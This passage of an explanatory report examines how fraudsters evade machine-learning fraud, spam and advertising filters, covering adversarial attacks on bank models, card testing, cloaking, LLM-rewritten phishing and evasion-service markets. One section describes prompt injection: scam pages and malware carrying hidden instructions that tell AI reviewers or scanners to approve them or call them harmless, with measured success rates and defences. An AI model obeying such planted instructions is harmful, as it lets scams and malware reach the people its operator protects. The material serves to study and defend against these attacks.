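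Carminati and colleagues measured how often such an attack also works on a model it wasn't designed for. They assumed a bank insider who could change aggregated features directly. Two standard methods from image research fooled the model they targeted at least 98% of the time, but the altered transactions fooled another model only 16% of the time.

Cartella and colleagues got a similar result against a system in commercial use. In the laboratory, they used 1,000 German loan applications and treated the rejected ones as fraud. The standard attack methods failed completely at first, because they stopped as soon as the fraud score fell below 50%, while the model rejected anything above 19%. Once the researchers corrected this, every attack succeeded, even when limited to realistic values and to fields that an applicant can change. In one case, changing the stated status of a checking account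 was enough.

They then submitted 44 altered fraudulent transactions to the live system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals, but automatically accepted only six, or 13.6%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 27%. The researchers had assumed that the attacker had data to train a substitute model, but few outsiders have such data. At 13.6%, an attacker would be refused about six times for every success. That might be acceptable to someone who can apply again under another name, but not to a thief who loses a card with each refusal.

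### Learning from refusals

FRAUD-RLA describes an attack of the same name that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. Here the reward is an approved payment. Every attempt counts toward the result, so the program has to balance trying new kinds of payment against repeating those that have worked. The attack doesn't require stolen bank data or the victim's history.

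Lunghi and colleagues tested it on simulated card payments, among other data. The table gives the average success rate over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts. The last column is for a simpler attacker who imitates a sample of ordinary payments and never learns from refusals.

| Detector | What the attacker controls | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
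| Random forest | All features | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest | All except card and terminal history | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | All features | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network | All except card and terminal history | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

Someone who has just bought a stolen card number realistically wouldn't know the card's transaction history. With that history hidden, the program learned almost nothing against the random forest. The random forest refused 2,880 of its 4,000 attempts and already missed 18% of ordinary fraud, so the program raised the pass rate by at most ten percentage points. Against the neural network, the program was refused only about 60 times in its first 300 attempts and soon got nearly everything through.

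The two detectors had caught almost the same share of ordinary fraud, 82% and 81%, but the neural network was far easier to evade. A bank that compared them only on past fraud would have had no reason to prefer either. In the study of banking detectors, a neural network was also easier to evade than a random forest. On the public card dataset the difference was smaller, and the program often got about 90% of payments past the random forest too. For that dataset, however, the researchers had to assign the abstract features to the three groups at random.

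The program needs little prior knowledge, but it was tested against an unusually passive defender. The detector was one classifier and a rule against extreme values. It was never retrained during the attack, and nothing linked one attempt to the next. The researchers also trained it on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments. A real payment company that received 300 strange payments from one source would probably react before the program had learned much.

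### Card testing

Criminals already use trial and error on payment systems, mostly to find out which stolen cards still work rather than to learn about the fraud filter. In card testing, someone with a list of stolen card numbers makes small payments, then uses or sells the cards that are accepted. A refusal may mean that the owner has canceled the card or that the filter has flagged the payment, and the thief often can't tell which.

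These attempts can be detected by their repetition. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) examines 2,880 payment histories, including those of fraudsters who changed cards, devices or timing to get past controls, and of honest customers whose behavior looked similar. A model trained without fraud labels grouped 374 of the histories together, most of them fraudulent or similar to fraud. In this group, the median time between a payment and the next adjusted attempt was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours in the other histories, and 96% of the new attempts were at the same merchant, compared with 71%. In one history, the third attempt succeeded two minutes after the first. Defenders can confuse such attempts with honest ones, because customers whose cards fail at a checkout also try again quickly.

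Payment companies can find many more such patterns than a single shop can. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, announced in May 2025 that a new model had raised its detection of card-testing attacks on large customers from 59% to 97%. These are Stripe's own figures, and they measure the share of attacks detected rather than the share of cards, so a thief may have tested hundreds of cards before the model recognized an attack.

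Weak evidence of fraud becomes strong when many payments share a device or an address. Suppose a minor oddity occurs in 5% of honest payments and 30% of fraudulent ones. That is too weak to judge a single payment by. But if 100 payments come through the same device and all are honest, about five should show the oddity, and the chance that 20 or more do is about one in ten million. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) presents a detection method of this kind. Attackers can avoid it by mixing in harmless traffic or changing the details that give them away, but both cost money and reduce the return on the attack. The method is weak against fraudsters who make only a few scattered attempts, which its designers accept because a single large burst can cost millions of dollars.

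### Opening an account

A thief who wants to open an account to receive money, or to borrow it under a new identity, has to get past the checks on new accounts. A bank typically compares the applicant's details with official or credit records, examines a photograph of an identity document, and compares the photo on the document with a live selfie. It also considers reputation signals, such as the age of the applicant's email address and whether the same device has opened other accounts.

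A synthetic identity combines real details, such as somebody's government identification number, with an invented name or birth date. The combined identity belongs to no real person who would notice the account and complain, so the bank may never reliably learn that it was fraudulent. When the borrower disappears, the loss can look like an ordinary unpaid loan. Official and industry totals for synthetic identity fraud are therefore unusually uncertain.

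In a face-swap attack, software puts the face from an identity document onto a live video of the fraudster. Hong Kong police described a 2023 case in which criminals used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts, and used deepfakes to fool facial recognition at least 20 times. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial-crime office, FinCEN, warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, particularly in fraudulent identity documents. These reports show that criminals use the method and sometimes succeed, but not how often they succeed, because banks can't count the fake applicants they failed to recognize.

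Face-swapping comes closer to the bolder forecast than most of the fraud in this section, because criminals use one learned model to fool another. But the software is designed to produce a convincing face, which would also fool a human clerk, and it does not have to exploit a specific weakness in the bank's model.

Before misusing a new account, fraudsters can also make it look established by slowly building up routine-looking activity, which *TRIDENT-Seq* calls account warming. This defeats simple rules against new accounts, but the fraudster has to wait and maintain the account, and loses that work when the bank closes it.

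### Reviewing advertisers

Fraudsters on advertising platforms are also paying customers. A platform typically checks an advertisement's text and images, the web page it links to, and the account's identity, payment method and past behavior. Automated systems make most of these decisions, and human reviewers handle some of the uncertain cases.

Fraudulent advertisers can use cloaking to get past the check on their web page, as phishers do to get past security scanners. The advertiser's server shows a harmless shop to any visitor that looks like a reviewer. The platform's classifier may judge that page correctly, so improving the classifier doesn't help. The platform has to make its visits look like those of ordinary users, repeat them after approving the advertisement, and take users' reports seriously. If each disguised visit has a one in five chance of reaching the real page, ten independent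 visits have an 89% chance of finding it. Some advertisers also write hidden instructions for the language models that review advertisements, a form of prompt injection.

The platform's income affects how much suspicion it will tolerate. A bank often has to reimburse a defrauded customer, so the thief's gain is roughly the bank's loss, as Roussillon and Loiseau note in justifying their model of fraud. An advertising platform usually doesn't reimburse victims. If it considers only its own money, it will reject an advertisement when

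p > advertising revenue / platform's cost if the advertisement is a scam

Suppose an advertisement brings in $950, and a scam would cost the platform $1,000 in complaints, lost users and possible fines. Rejecting the ad then makes financial sense only when the probability of fraud is above 95%. If the platform also had to repay victims $4,000, the threshold would fall to 19%. These numbers are invented, and no evidence shows that any platform uses this formula, but they illustrate how a company with a good classifier can still choose a very lenient threshold.

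The November 2025 Reuters article that revealed Meta's 95% rule for banning advertisers also reported that the company had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In the internal documents Reuters cited, Meta estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which earned it about $7 billion a year. One document put the income from scam advertisements with greater legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, and said this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement.

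Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the true share was lower but gave no new figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Reports could have fallen because there were fewer scams or because users found them harder to recognize. Even if the true share were 2% of revenue, it would be more than $3 billion a year.

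The article increased the legal pressure on Meta. Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, asked federal regulators to investigate, and in December 2025 the US Virgin Islands sued the company over scam advertisements. Meta has also worked with the police. In June 2026, *Meta, Starlink and Microsoft team up with the FBI* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported an operation against scam networks targeting Americans, in which the partners deleted more than 1.4 million accounts and the FBI arrested 63 people. Scammers can replace deleted accounts, but arrests raise their expected loss from punishment, which a higher rejection rate alone does not.

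### A scam network on Threads

Engadget's *Threads' ubiquitous Mr Beast spam is part of a massive crypto scam* describes a network of accounts that advertised for free on Threads, Meta's text-based social platform. The accounts replied to popular posts with an odd phrase and a blurry screenshot of an invented newspaper story, which claimed that the YouTuber MrBeast was giving away money on a website. Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, linked the posts to more than 10,000 fake "crypto casino" sites.

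The sites offer new users free credit and then report large winnings. Krebs on Security (2025) described similar sites, advertised on the chat service Discord, that refused to pay out and asked for a deposit when users tried to collect.

The replies gave the web address only inside the picture, often inconspicuously, so the user had to find it and type it in. Edwards thinks that Meta's systems had been detecting the sites too quickly when the scammers posted ordinary links. He also believes that the scammers were trying many versions of each post to learn which ones escaped detection and which ones attracted the most views. If he is right, they were systematically querying a live filter, as the bolder forecast predicted. But spammers were putting text inside pictures in 2005, and marketers ordinarily test several versions of an advertisement.

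Hiding the web address must reduce the number of victims, because few people will enlarge a blurry picture and copy the address from it. The scammers could accept this loss because the posts cost little and were widely seen. Engadget found a handful of accounts with nearly a million views in 30 days. At the rate Liu and colleagues measured for cryptocurrency livestreams, 4 payments per 100,000 views, a million views would lead to 40 payments. The real number could be much lower, since many of the 10,000 sites had very little traffic.

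The fake newspaper screenshots had been appearing for more than a year and had become a joke among users. Mark Beare of Malwarebytes, which sells scam protection, told Engadget that Meta had good detection models and that the problem was priority. Meta took down some of the accounts but did not comment for the article, so we can't tell whether its filters missed the posts or it chose not to act on weaker evidence.

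A scam that gets past a social network's filter may still be stopped at the payment stage. Arntz (2026) reports in *Deepfake Elon Musk nearly costs viewers $4.7 million in crypto* that Coinbase blocked $4.7 million in attempted payments to one such scam. The figure covers only what Coinbase stopped, and some victims may have paid through other exchanges.

### Reported losses

Americans lost more than $893 million to AI-related crime in 2025, according to FBI figures cited in *AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026). The category covers crime that involved AI in any role, so the figure doesn't measure losses from filter evasion. It can include a phone call with a cloned voice, which may never pass through a content filter, and leave out a stolen-card payment that got past a bank's model without the criminal using AI. The FBI's internet crime statistics also rely on complaints, and victims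 can't report AI use they didn't notice.

The AI-related losses of 2025 equal about 5% of the $16.6 billion in losses from all internet crime that the FBI recorded in 2024.

Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues cite worldwide payment fraud losses of $9.84 billion in 2011 and $32.39 billion in 2020, and Fok and colleagues cite £574.2 million in card fraud in the United Kingdom in 2020. These totals don't separate fraud that evaded a filter from fraud that no filter examined, or from fraud that a filter flagged but someone approved anyway.

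## Filters that use language models, and attackers who use them

A filter that adds up word weights can miss a scam written entirely in ordinary words. The filter's operator can use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to judge what the sender is trying to make the recipient do. The operator gives the model written instructions, such as a description of phishing, followed by the message. The model returns a verdict, often with reasons.

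*ChatSpamDetector* (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to combine clues from each email's body and its headers, which record the sender and the route. One phishing email imitated a cryptocurrency company but spelled its name with accented letters. GPT-4 still recognized the company and cited the odd spelling as a sign that the sender was trying to evade spam filters. GPT-4 also caught 124 phishing emails that impersonated no brand, by identifying how they manipulated the reader. Cloudflare, which sells email security, uses language models to label unwanted mail by intent, urgency and deception. Previously it could sort millions of messages only into coarse categories.

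Filtering with a language model costs much more than adding up weights. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) searched half a million emails for passwords, card numbers and similar secrets. A conventional tool did this for $1.50, and the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100, or $120 to $200 per million emails. Filtering is a different task, but the model must still process every message. Storm's competitors paid a little under $80 to have a million messages sent, so at these prices a defender could pay more to check a message than a spammer pays to send it. An operator can save money by running a cheap classifier first and using the language model only for messages near the threshold.

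### Orders addressed to the filter

Suppose a fraudulent advertisement includes an instruction to the reviewer to approve it. The instruction might change the ad's score in a naive Bayes filter by half a point, but it cannot change the filter's weights or threshold.

A language model receives the operator's instructions and the advertisement as one text. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, explains that such models cannot distinguish instructions from data. If the model follows an instruction that the advertiser put in the advertisement, it may approve the advertisement even if the fraud is obvious. This is prompt injection in the narrow sense, which excludes the harmless padding that some companies also call prompt injection.

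A single instruction that the filter's language model obeys can be enough to get any scam through, whereas a spammer who pads a message with innocent words needs more of them the worse the message scores. The instruction can also be invisible to customers, so the attacker doesn't have to lose victims by blurring a logo or misspelling a word.

In March 2026 Unit 42 described what it believed was the first reported attempt to use this method against an AI system that reviews advertisements. In December 2025 it had found a scam page selling "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it.

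Unit 42 showed only an attempted attack, although it used the word "bypass" in its heading. It knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a live ad-checking system.

The page supports the bolder forecast better than most spammers' tricks do, because its author was attacking the learned model itself. But the attack required no substitute model or computed perturbation, so anyone who can write an instruction can try it.

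People have also hidden instructions in malware to mislead the language models that scan it. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a malicious program containing instructions for any language model analyzing it to report it as harmless. The program looked like an unfinished experiment, and the instructions failed against the models Check Point tried. In December 2025 Koi Security reported a similar note in a malicious package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The note had no effect on what the package did, so its author presumably wrote it for AI scanners, but Koi did not show that it had fooled one.

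### How common these orders are, and how often they work

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2–3 billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Researchers sorted the matches with a language model and checked the results by hand. Most matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. The real injections were mainly pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and instructions for AI agents to stay away. The few attempts at theft or destruction were unsophisticated.

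Google found 32% more malicious injections in the February 2026 archive than in the November 2025 one. It gave no totals, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint did see the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organized tooling.

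In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 hosts (roughly, websites) out of 24.8 million. The true numbers must be higher, since the search could find only familiar wording.

Site operators had written about four fifths of these injections themselves. Including further cases from two other sources, about 4,000 injections tried to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 tried to identify AI visitors, and 1,500 tried to improve somebody's reputation. In Unit 42's own data, 9.5% of injections aimed to get content past AI moderation. (The accompanying chart gives 5.5%, but its shares add up to about 100% only with the higher figure.)

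These surveys provide little evidence of how often attackers send such instructions to filters. Common Crawl contains no private email and very little social media, and a fraudulent advertiser has no reason to put an injection on a page that no filter will check.

Khodayari and colleagues also measured how often the injections worked by having 13 language models summarize web pages that contained them, in 5,200 trials. When the models received a page as plain text, they followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials, and the smaller models did worst. When the page kept some of its structure, which helps a model tell a comment or a heading from the main text, the rate was 0.2–1.1%.

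Even a low success rate could be useful to an attacker who can repeat the instruction. If each of 24 instructions on a page had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one would work 21% of the time. At 8% each, the figure would be 86%. These figures are probably far too high, because a model that ignores one instruction is likely to ignore similar ones. Summarizing a page is also a different task from reviewing an advertisement.

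### Defending the reviewing model

An operator can mark untrusted content so that the model can tell it apart from the operator's instructions, a technique called spotlighting. Developers also train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, and include examples of prompt injection in the training. According to Unit 42, such training reduces known threats "to some extent". Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem that developers can solve once and then leave alone.

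The operator can add a second model that only looks for instructions aimed at a model. If the reviewing model follows 2% of such instructions and the second model misses 10% of them, only 0.2% succeed, provided the two fail independently. They may not if both are language models, since the same instruction could mislead both. An ordinary classifier is safer in this role because it doesn't follow instructions, though an attacker can still pad the text to lower its score.

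A detector like this can leave an attacker worse off for using prompt injection. Suppose 5% of a scammer's advertisements pass without an injection, and adding one makes the model approve 2% of the rest. The pass rate rises to 6.9%. If a detector then catches nine in ten advertisements that contain an injection, the pass rate falls to 0.7%, below the 5% that would pass without one.

Honest sites also write instructions for AI systems, mostly to keep those systems away from their content. A filter that treated every such instruction as proof of fraud would therefore block some honest publishers.

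Instructions injected into a page don't change reputation signals, such as the advertiser's payment method and the age of its domain. The operator can also let the language model's output raise a suspicion score but not lower it, as in the monotonic malware detectors. A successful injection then removes the model's contribution, but the advertisement still has to pass every other check. As with those detectors, this design produces more false positives.

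### What language models save attackers

Besides writing hidden filler, a language model can reword the visible message for each recipient. *Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which Hazell used language models to write personalized phishing emails to more than 600 British members of parliament, at a fraction of a cent per email.

Writing each message individually with a language model is cheap for targeted fraud but expensive for ordinary spam. At a tenth of a cent per message, a million messages cost $1,000, while Storm's pharmacy campaign earned only about $4 in commission per million messages. A pharmacy spammer would do better to generate 1,000 versions for $1 and send each to 1,000 people. This gives a filter less repetition to learn from, but there are still 1,000 identical copies of each version.

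Language models also let criminals work in languages they don't know. Carlini and colleagues translated a sample of emails and searched them for passwords. A conventional tool found only 21 passwords in each of Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, less than a tenth as many as in English. The language model's results varied by only 6% between languages. The test was about searching stolen mail, but a gang can use the same models to write to victims in those languages.

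AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, could also do some of the skilled trial and error that evasion requires. In the phishing contest, assuming a day of work cost $200, careful work with few queries was cheaper than automated guessing if a query cost more than about 19 cents. If an agent could do either job equally well for a hypothetical $20 a day, that threshold would fall to about 2 cents.

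Cheap labor would therefore make attackers less dependent on huge numbers of queries, which are easy to notice. It wouldn't reduce the loss from each failed query. For example, a card thief still loses a card when the bank refuses a payment, whether a person or a language model chose the amount.

### Rewritten phishing against mail filters

Afane and colleagues tested whether rewriting phishing emails helps them get past filters. They had GPT-4o, a language model, rewrite the subject and body of 600 phishing emails from a public collection while keeping the request in each email the same. In one version they gave the model only a description of the task, and in the other they added three examples. The table shows how many of the 600 emails each filter missed.

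| Filter | Originals | Rewritten | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin (free software) | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 82 | 182 |
| Logistic regression | 31 | 85 | 140 |

Gmail's filter missed 1.8% of the originals and 19.5% of the emails rewritten with examples, a more than tenfold increase. The originals contained many words that the filters associated with phishing, while the rewritten versions sounded more like routine business mail. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) compared texts numerically and also found that phishing written by language models was more similar to legitimate mail than older phishing was.

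Using a language model as the filter helped only partly. On a second collection of 400 longer scam emails, GPT-4o missed one of the originals, 28 of the rewritten ones and 35 of those rewritten with examples. Gemini 1.5 missed 14, 76 and 89, more than Gmail's ordinary filter, which missed 4, 49 and 51.

The original emails came from well-known public collections, so the filters may have been unusually good at recognizing them, which would exaggerate the effect of rewriting. The researchers sent only small numbers of emails to test accounts, so they did not measure the effect of the blocklisting that a mass mailing would face. They also did not test whether rewriting made people more or less likely to fall for the emails.

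Retraining restored much of the lost accuracy, as it did with padded spam. Afane and colleagues trained three simple classifiers on collections that included rewritten phishing, and their accuracy on rewritten emails rose by about 10–13%, with the best reaching 94.4%. The rewritten emails used for training and testing came from the same kind of model, so the test didn't measure how well the classifiers would handle phishing written by a different model.

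### Frauds that used to cost too much

Carlini and colleagues argue that language models matter mainly because they change which attacks are worth making. They use a simpler version of the profit formula:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a weakness and developing the attack

Until recently, attackers had to choose between targeting many people and preparing carefully for a few, because preparation took human time. Suppose a fraudster spends half an hour studying each target, at $20 an hour, and one target in 500 pays $2,000. Each target brings in $4 on average but costs $10, so the fraud loses money. If a language model does the preparation for 10 cents per target, the fraudster makes $3.90 per target. Even if a tenth of the model's messages are unusable, the profit is still $3.50, so the fraudster can tolerate mistakes that most businesses could not.

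The researchers tested the idea on emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Language models found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, with fewer false matches. Given each employee's emails, one model identified a man who was having an affair with a coworker, which a criminal could have used for blackmail. Searching the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars. The researchers considered several of their attacks too expensive in May 2025 but expected prices to keep falling. GPT-4o mini was already over 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 was at launch, and it was better at finding passwords.

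They also wrote that language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, but that is no longer true. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that in one set of tests with the Firefox browser, an Anthropic model produced two working attacks and Anthropic's newer Mythos model produced 181.

The same digest describes EvilTokens, a criminal service that sells the kind of tailored fraud Carlini and colleagues predicted. Its customers don't need to know anything about AI. The service steals access to a victim's email account, and its language models search up to 5,000 messages for account numbers, payments and deadlines. The models then draft a fraudulent payment request that refers to real conversations and imitates the victim's style.

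Such a message contains little for a filter to flag because it resembles the company's own mail. If the fraudster sends it from the stolen account, the sender's reputation is good as well. The new bank details may be the only sign of fraud, and the recipient's bank is more likely than a mail filter to notice them. Check Point Research does not report how many victims paid.

### Polished mail and sloppy mail

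Security companies disagree about how much language models have changed ordinary crime. KnowBe4's *What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* reports that 86% of phishing attacks over six months had some AI assistance. The company sells anti-phishing training, and "some" assistance could range from corrected grammar to a fully automated campaign.

According to Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), 54% of recipients click when attackers use AI in a phishing campaign, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. Microsoft calls this a 450% increase, but 54% is 4.5 times 12%, an increase of 350%. Microsoft does not explain how it obtained the figures. They match those of a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues with 101 participants, in which personalized emails got clicks from 54% of recipients whether AI or human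 experts wrote them, and generic phishing got clicks from 12%. If Microsoft's figures come from that experiment, they show that personalization works and that AI can do it as well as an expert, but they don't measure the effect of AI on real campaigns.

Proofpoint's *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026), published on December 4, disagrees, calling the reality "much sloppier" than the warnings. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports examples that Selena Larson, a researcher at the company, gave at a conference in November. One established phishing group used to write sophisticated emails posing as US government agencies. Since the group began using AI, the text of its emails often doesn't match the subject or the attachment, and is sometimes missing. Its AI-built websites look alike, which makes them easier to recognize. Larson also often finds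 AI-written malware that doesn't work, and thinks flawless grammar can make a message less believable.

Sloppy mail can still be profitable. Suppose AI cuts the cost of preparing a campaign from $1,000 to $50 but halves its income. A campaign that would have brought in $600 without AI goes from a $400 loss to a $250 profit, while the profit on one that would have brought in $10,000 falls from $9,000 to $4,950. Careless use of AI therefore helps small or inexperienced attackers but hurts established ones, like the group Larson described.

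Proofpoint has also warned about AI-written mail that is hard to detect. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes such mail evading familiar warning signs and presents the company's own method of detecting it by intent. Both accounts can be true, since attackers differ in skill. AI is also easier to recognize in a bad email than in a good one, so researchers who look for obvious traces will tend to find the careless attackers. Check Point Research notes that all the AI-driven operations in its digest were discovered through the attackers' own security mistakes or monitoring by AI companies, and none through the victims' defenses.

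Microsoft reported in April 2026 that a person typically still directs these attacks. Check Point Research reports that in a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, a single operator gave an AI coding agent 1,088 instructions over 34 sessions, and the agent ran 5,317 commands. The agent ran about five commands per instruction, but the operator still had to write an average of 32 instructions per session.

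## The market for evasion tools and services

A programmer who finds a way past a filter can use it to commit fraud or rent it to people who will. Renting often pays better, because one attacker's campaigns may earn too little to cover the cost of development.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool costs $60,000 to develop and $5,000 a month to keep working as filters change. A phisher who used it alone would earn an extra $2,000 a month, less than the upkeep. If the developer instead rents it to 100 phishers for $300 a month each, every phisher gains $1,700 a month and the developer takes in $30,000. After upkeep, the developer recovers the $60,000 in about two and a half months.

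Let D be the development cost, u the monthly upkeep, s the monthly subscription and t the number of months before defenders make the tool useless. The seller breaks even when

number of customers = (D / t + u) / s

A tool that lasts six months needs 50 customers, while one that lasts a single month needs 217.

The seller also carries less of the risk. A phisher pays the subscription even if the campaign earns nothing, and the seller never has to contact a victim or collect stolen money. Thomas, Huang and colleagues describe a similar division of risk between spammers and affiliate programs in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a 2015 survey of research on online crime. An affiliate program pays only the spammers who bring in sales, and a spammer whose program fails can move to another.

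Evasion services can be highly specialized. Someone selling fake handbags on Twitter could buy accounts from a merchant without knowing how to create them. The merchant in turn paid other people for internet addresses, phone numbers and solved CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups).

Some tools and services are easier to buy than others. *Plug and Prey?* (Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) applies an economic theory of when businesses make something and when they buy it. Under this theory, criminals would buy interchangeable goods, such as bulk accounts, because they can easily switch suppliers. They would be more likely to make anything that has to fit one job, such as highly customized malware. By the same reasoning, a method that works only against one bank's fraud model would be hard to sell.

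### What sellers offer

Crypting services alter malware so that antivirus products no longer recognize it. Bursztein, who was working against abuse at Google, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that such underground services were growing rapidly, but gave no prices. Some sellers offered a warranty that the altered malware would go undetected, which makes the seller bear some of the cost when an antivirus maker updates its detector.

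A much more expensive service signed malware to make it look trustworthy. A digital signature identifies a program's publisher, and a signed program is less likely to trigger security warnings, much as email from a sender with a good reputation is less likely to be blocked. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), a group that the company calls Fox Tempest used false identities to obtain genuine signing certificates, and from May 2025 it signed files that customers uploaded.

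The service cost $5,000 to $9,000, with faster access for those who paid more, according to The Hacker News (2026). Microsoft estimates that it made millions of dollars. The Record reports that the group had separate departments for infrastructure, customer relations and finance. Criminals had resold individual certificates for at least a decade, but Microsoft's lead investigator told CyberScoop that nobody had offered signing on this scale.

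Private scanners also help attackers evade antivirus products, but they leave the file unchanged and show the customer which products detect it. Public scanners provide the same information, but they share uploaded files with antivirus makers, so an attacker who tests malware there gives defenders a sample. Operators of private scanners promise to keep files secret, so that attackers can test malware without exposing it to defenders. The operators charge a fee, but the court cases described below don't include prices.

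Phishing kits help attackers evade mail filters and the security scanners that follow links. A kit typically includes message templates, copies of login pages and a dashboard of stolen passwords, and is sold by subscription. Cloudflare puts the starting price of one kit, Tycoon 2FA, at about $120. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* that EvilTokens, the service that searched stolen mailboxes with language models, charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month.

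Cloaking is also sold for use against search engines, security scanners and advertising reviewers. Thomas and colleagues call it a commodity in its own right but give no price. Some kits include it. Tycoon 2FA, for example, shows a harmless decoy page to visitors from the wrong location, according to CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*.

Accounts and internet addresses help attackers get around blocklists and limits on how much one user may send. Thomas and colleagues collected these advertised prices, which are now more than ten years old:

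| Good | What it helps to evade | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Solved CAPTCHAs | Checks for automated sign-ups | $1–2 per 1,000 |
| Answered phone checks | Checks on new accounts | $200 per 1,000 |
| Twitter accounts | Limits and bans on accounts | $1–20 per 1,000 |
| Hotmail accounts | Limits and bans on accounts | $4–30 per 1,000 |
| Google accounts with a verified phone number | Limits and bans on accounts | $80–500 per 1,000 |
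| 150 internet addresses | Address blocklists | $25 a month |
| 15,000–30,000 internet addresses | Address blocklists | $250 a month |

Advertised prices can be misleading because some sellers are swindlers and others charge far more than their competitors. Some sellers, for example, charge up to $20 per 1,000 CAPTCHA solutions.

Buyers pay for domains individually and use them to evade website blocklists. Each domain is cheap, but buyers need a steady supply. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which 40% of scam domains lasted less than 120 hours.

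These prices partly determine how many queries an attacker can afford. When Google began requiring phone verification, the price of a Google account rose from about 3 cents to 50 cents. If the attacker loses one account with every failed query, an increase of that size would make skilled work that needs few queries cheaper than automated guessing in the phishing-contest example.

Bursztein argues that limits on attempts are a major reason for the trade in accounts and addresses. Spammers can also use accounts to poison a filter. Some of the most advanced groups reported large amounts of their own spam to Gmail as "not spam", hoping to teach the filter to accept it. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is direct evidence for the bolder forecast, since the spammers were targeting the way the model learned. Gmail can limit how much any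 one user's reports count, but this gives spammers a reason to buy more accounts.

### Scan4You and AVCheck

The best-documented private scanner is Scan4You, which Ruslans Bondars ran from at least 2009 until 2016. It had at least thousands of users, according to the US Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. One customer tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from a retailer, which spent about $292 million as a result. Another used it while developing Citadel, a malware kit that infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. Citadel's developer built Scan4You into the kit so that Citadel's users could test their files without visiting the scanner's website.

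Police arrested Bondars and a second operator, Jurijs Martisevs, in Latvia in 2017. In 2018 a US court sentenced Bondars to 14 years in prison and found a loss of $20.5 billion. Most of that loss must have come from his customers' crimes, for which Bondars was legally responsible even though he had avoided the practical risks of committing them.

Thousands of criminals relied on Scan4You, a counter-antivirus service that Trend Micro, one of its targets, could partly observe. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* explains that the service stopped files from reaching the company but still sent it queries about the reputation of web addresses. Malware authors usually checked their addresses just before starting a campaign. From 2012 on, Trend Micro could see these checks, and it often blocked new malicious domains before anyone had used them.

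When Scan4You went offline in May 2017, Trend Micro expected its customers to move to the only major rival still operating. But the rival's traffic did not grow significantly, so Trend Micro concluded that most customers had stopped using public services of this kind. They may have run their own tests instead, which Trend Micro might not have been able to see.

Demand for these scanners continued, and by 2025 criminals were using another large one, AVCheck, which CyberScoop (2025) reports had related crypting services. A customer could disguise a file, test it and try again until no product detected it. On May 27, 2025, US authorities working with Dutch and Finnish police seized four domains and a server. The US Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that investigators had made undercover purchases and found links between the services and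 ransomware groups. The department announced no arrests and gave no figures for customers or income, so the effect of this seizure is much harder to judge than that of the Scan4You case.

### Phishing services after a takedown

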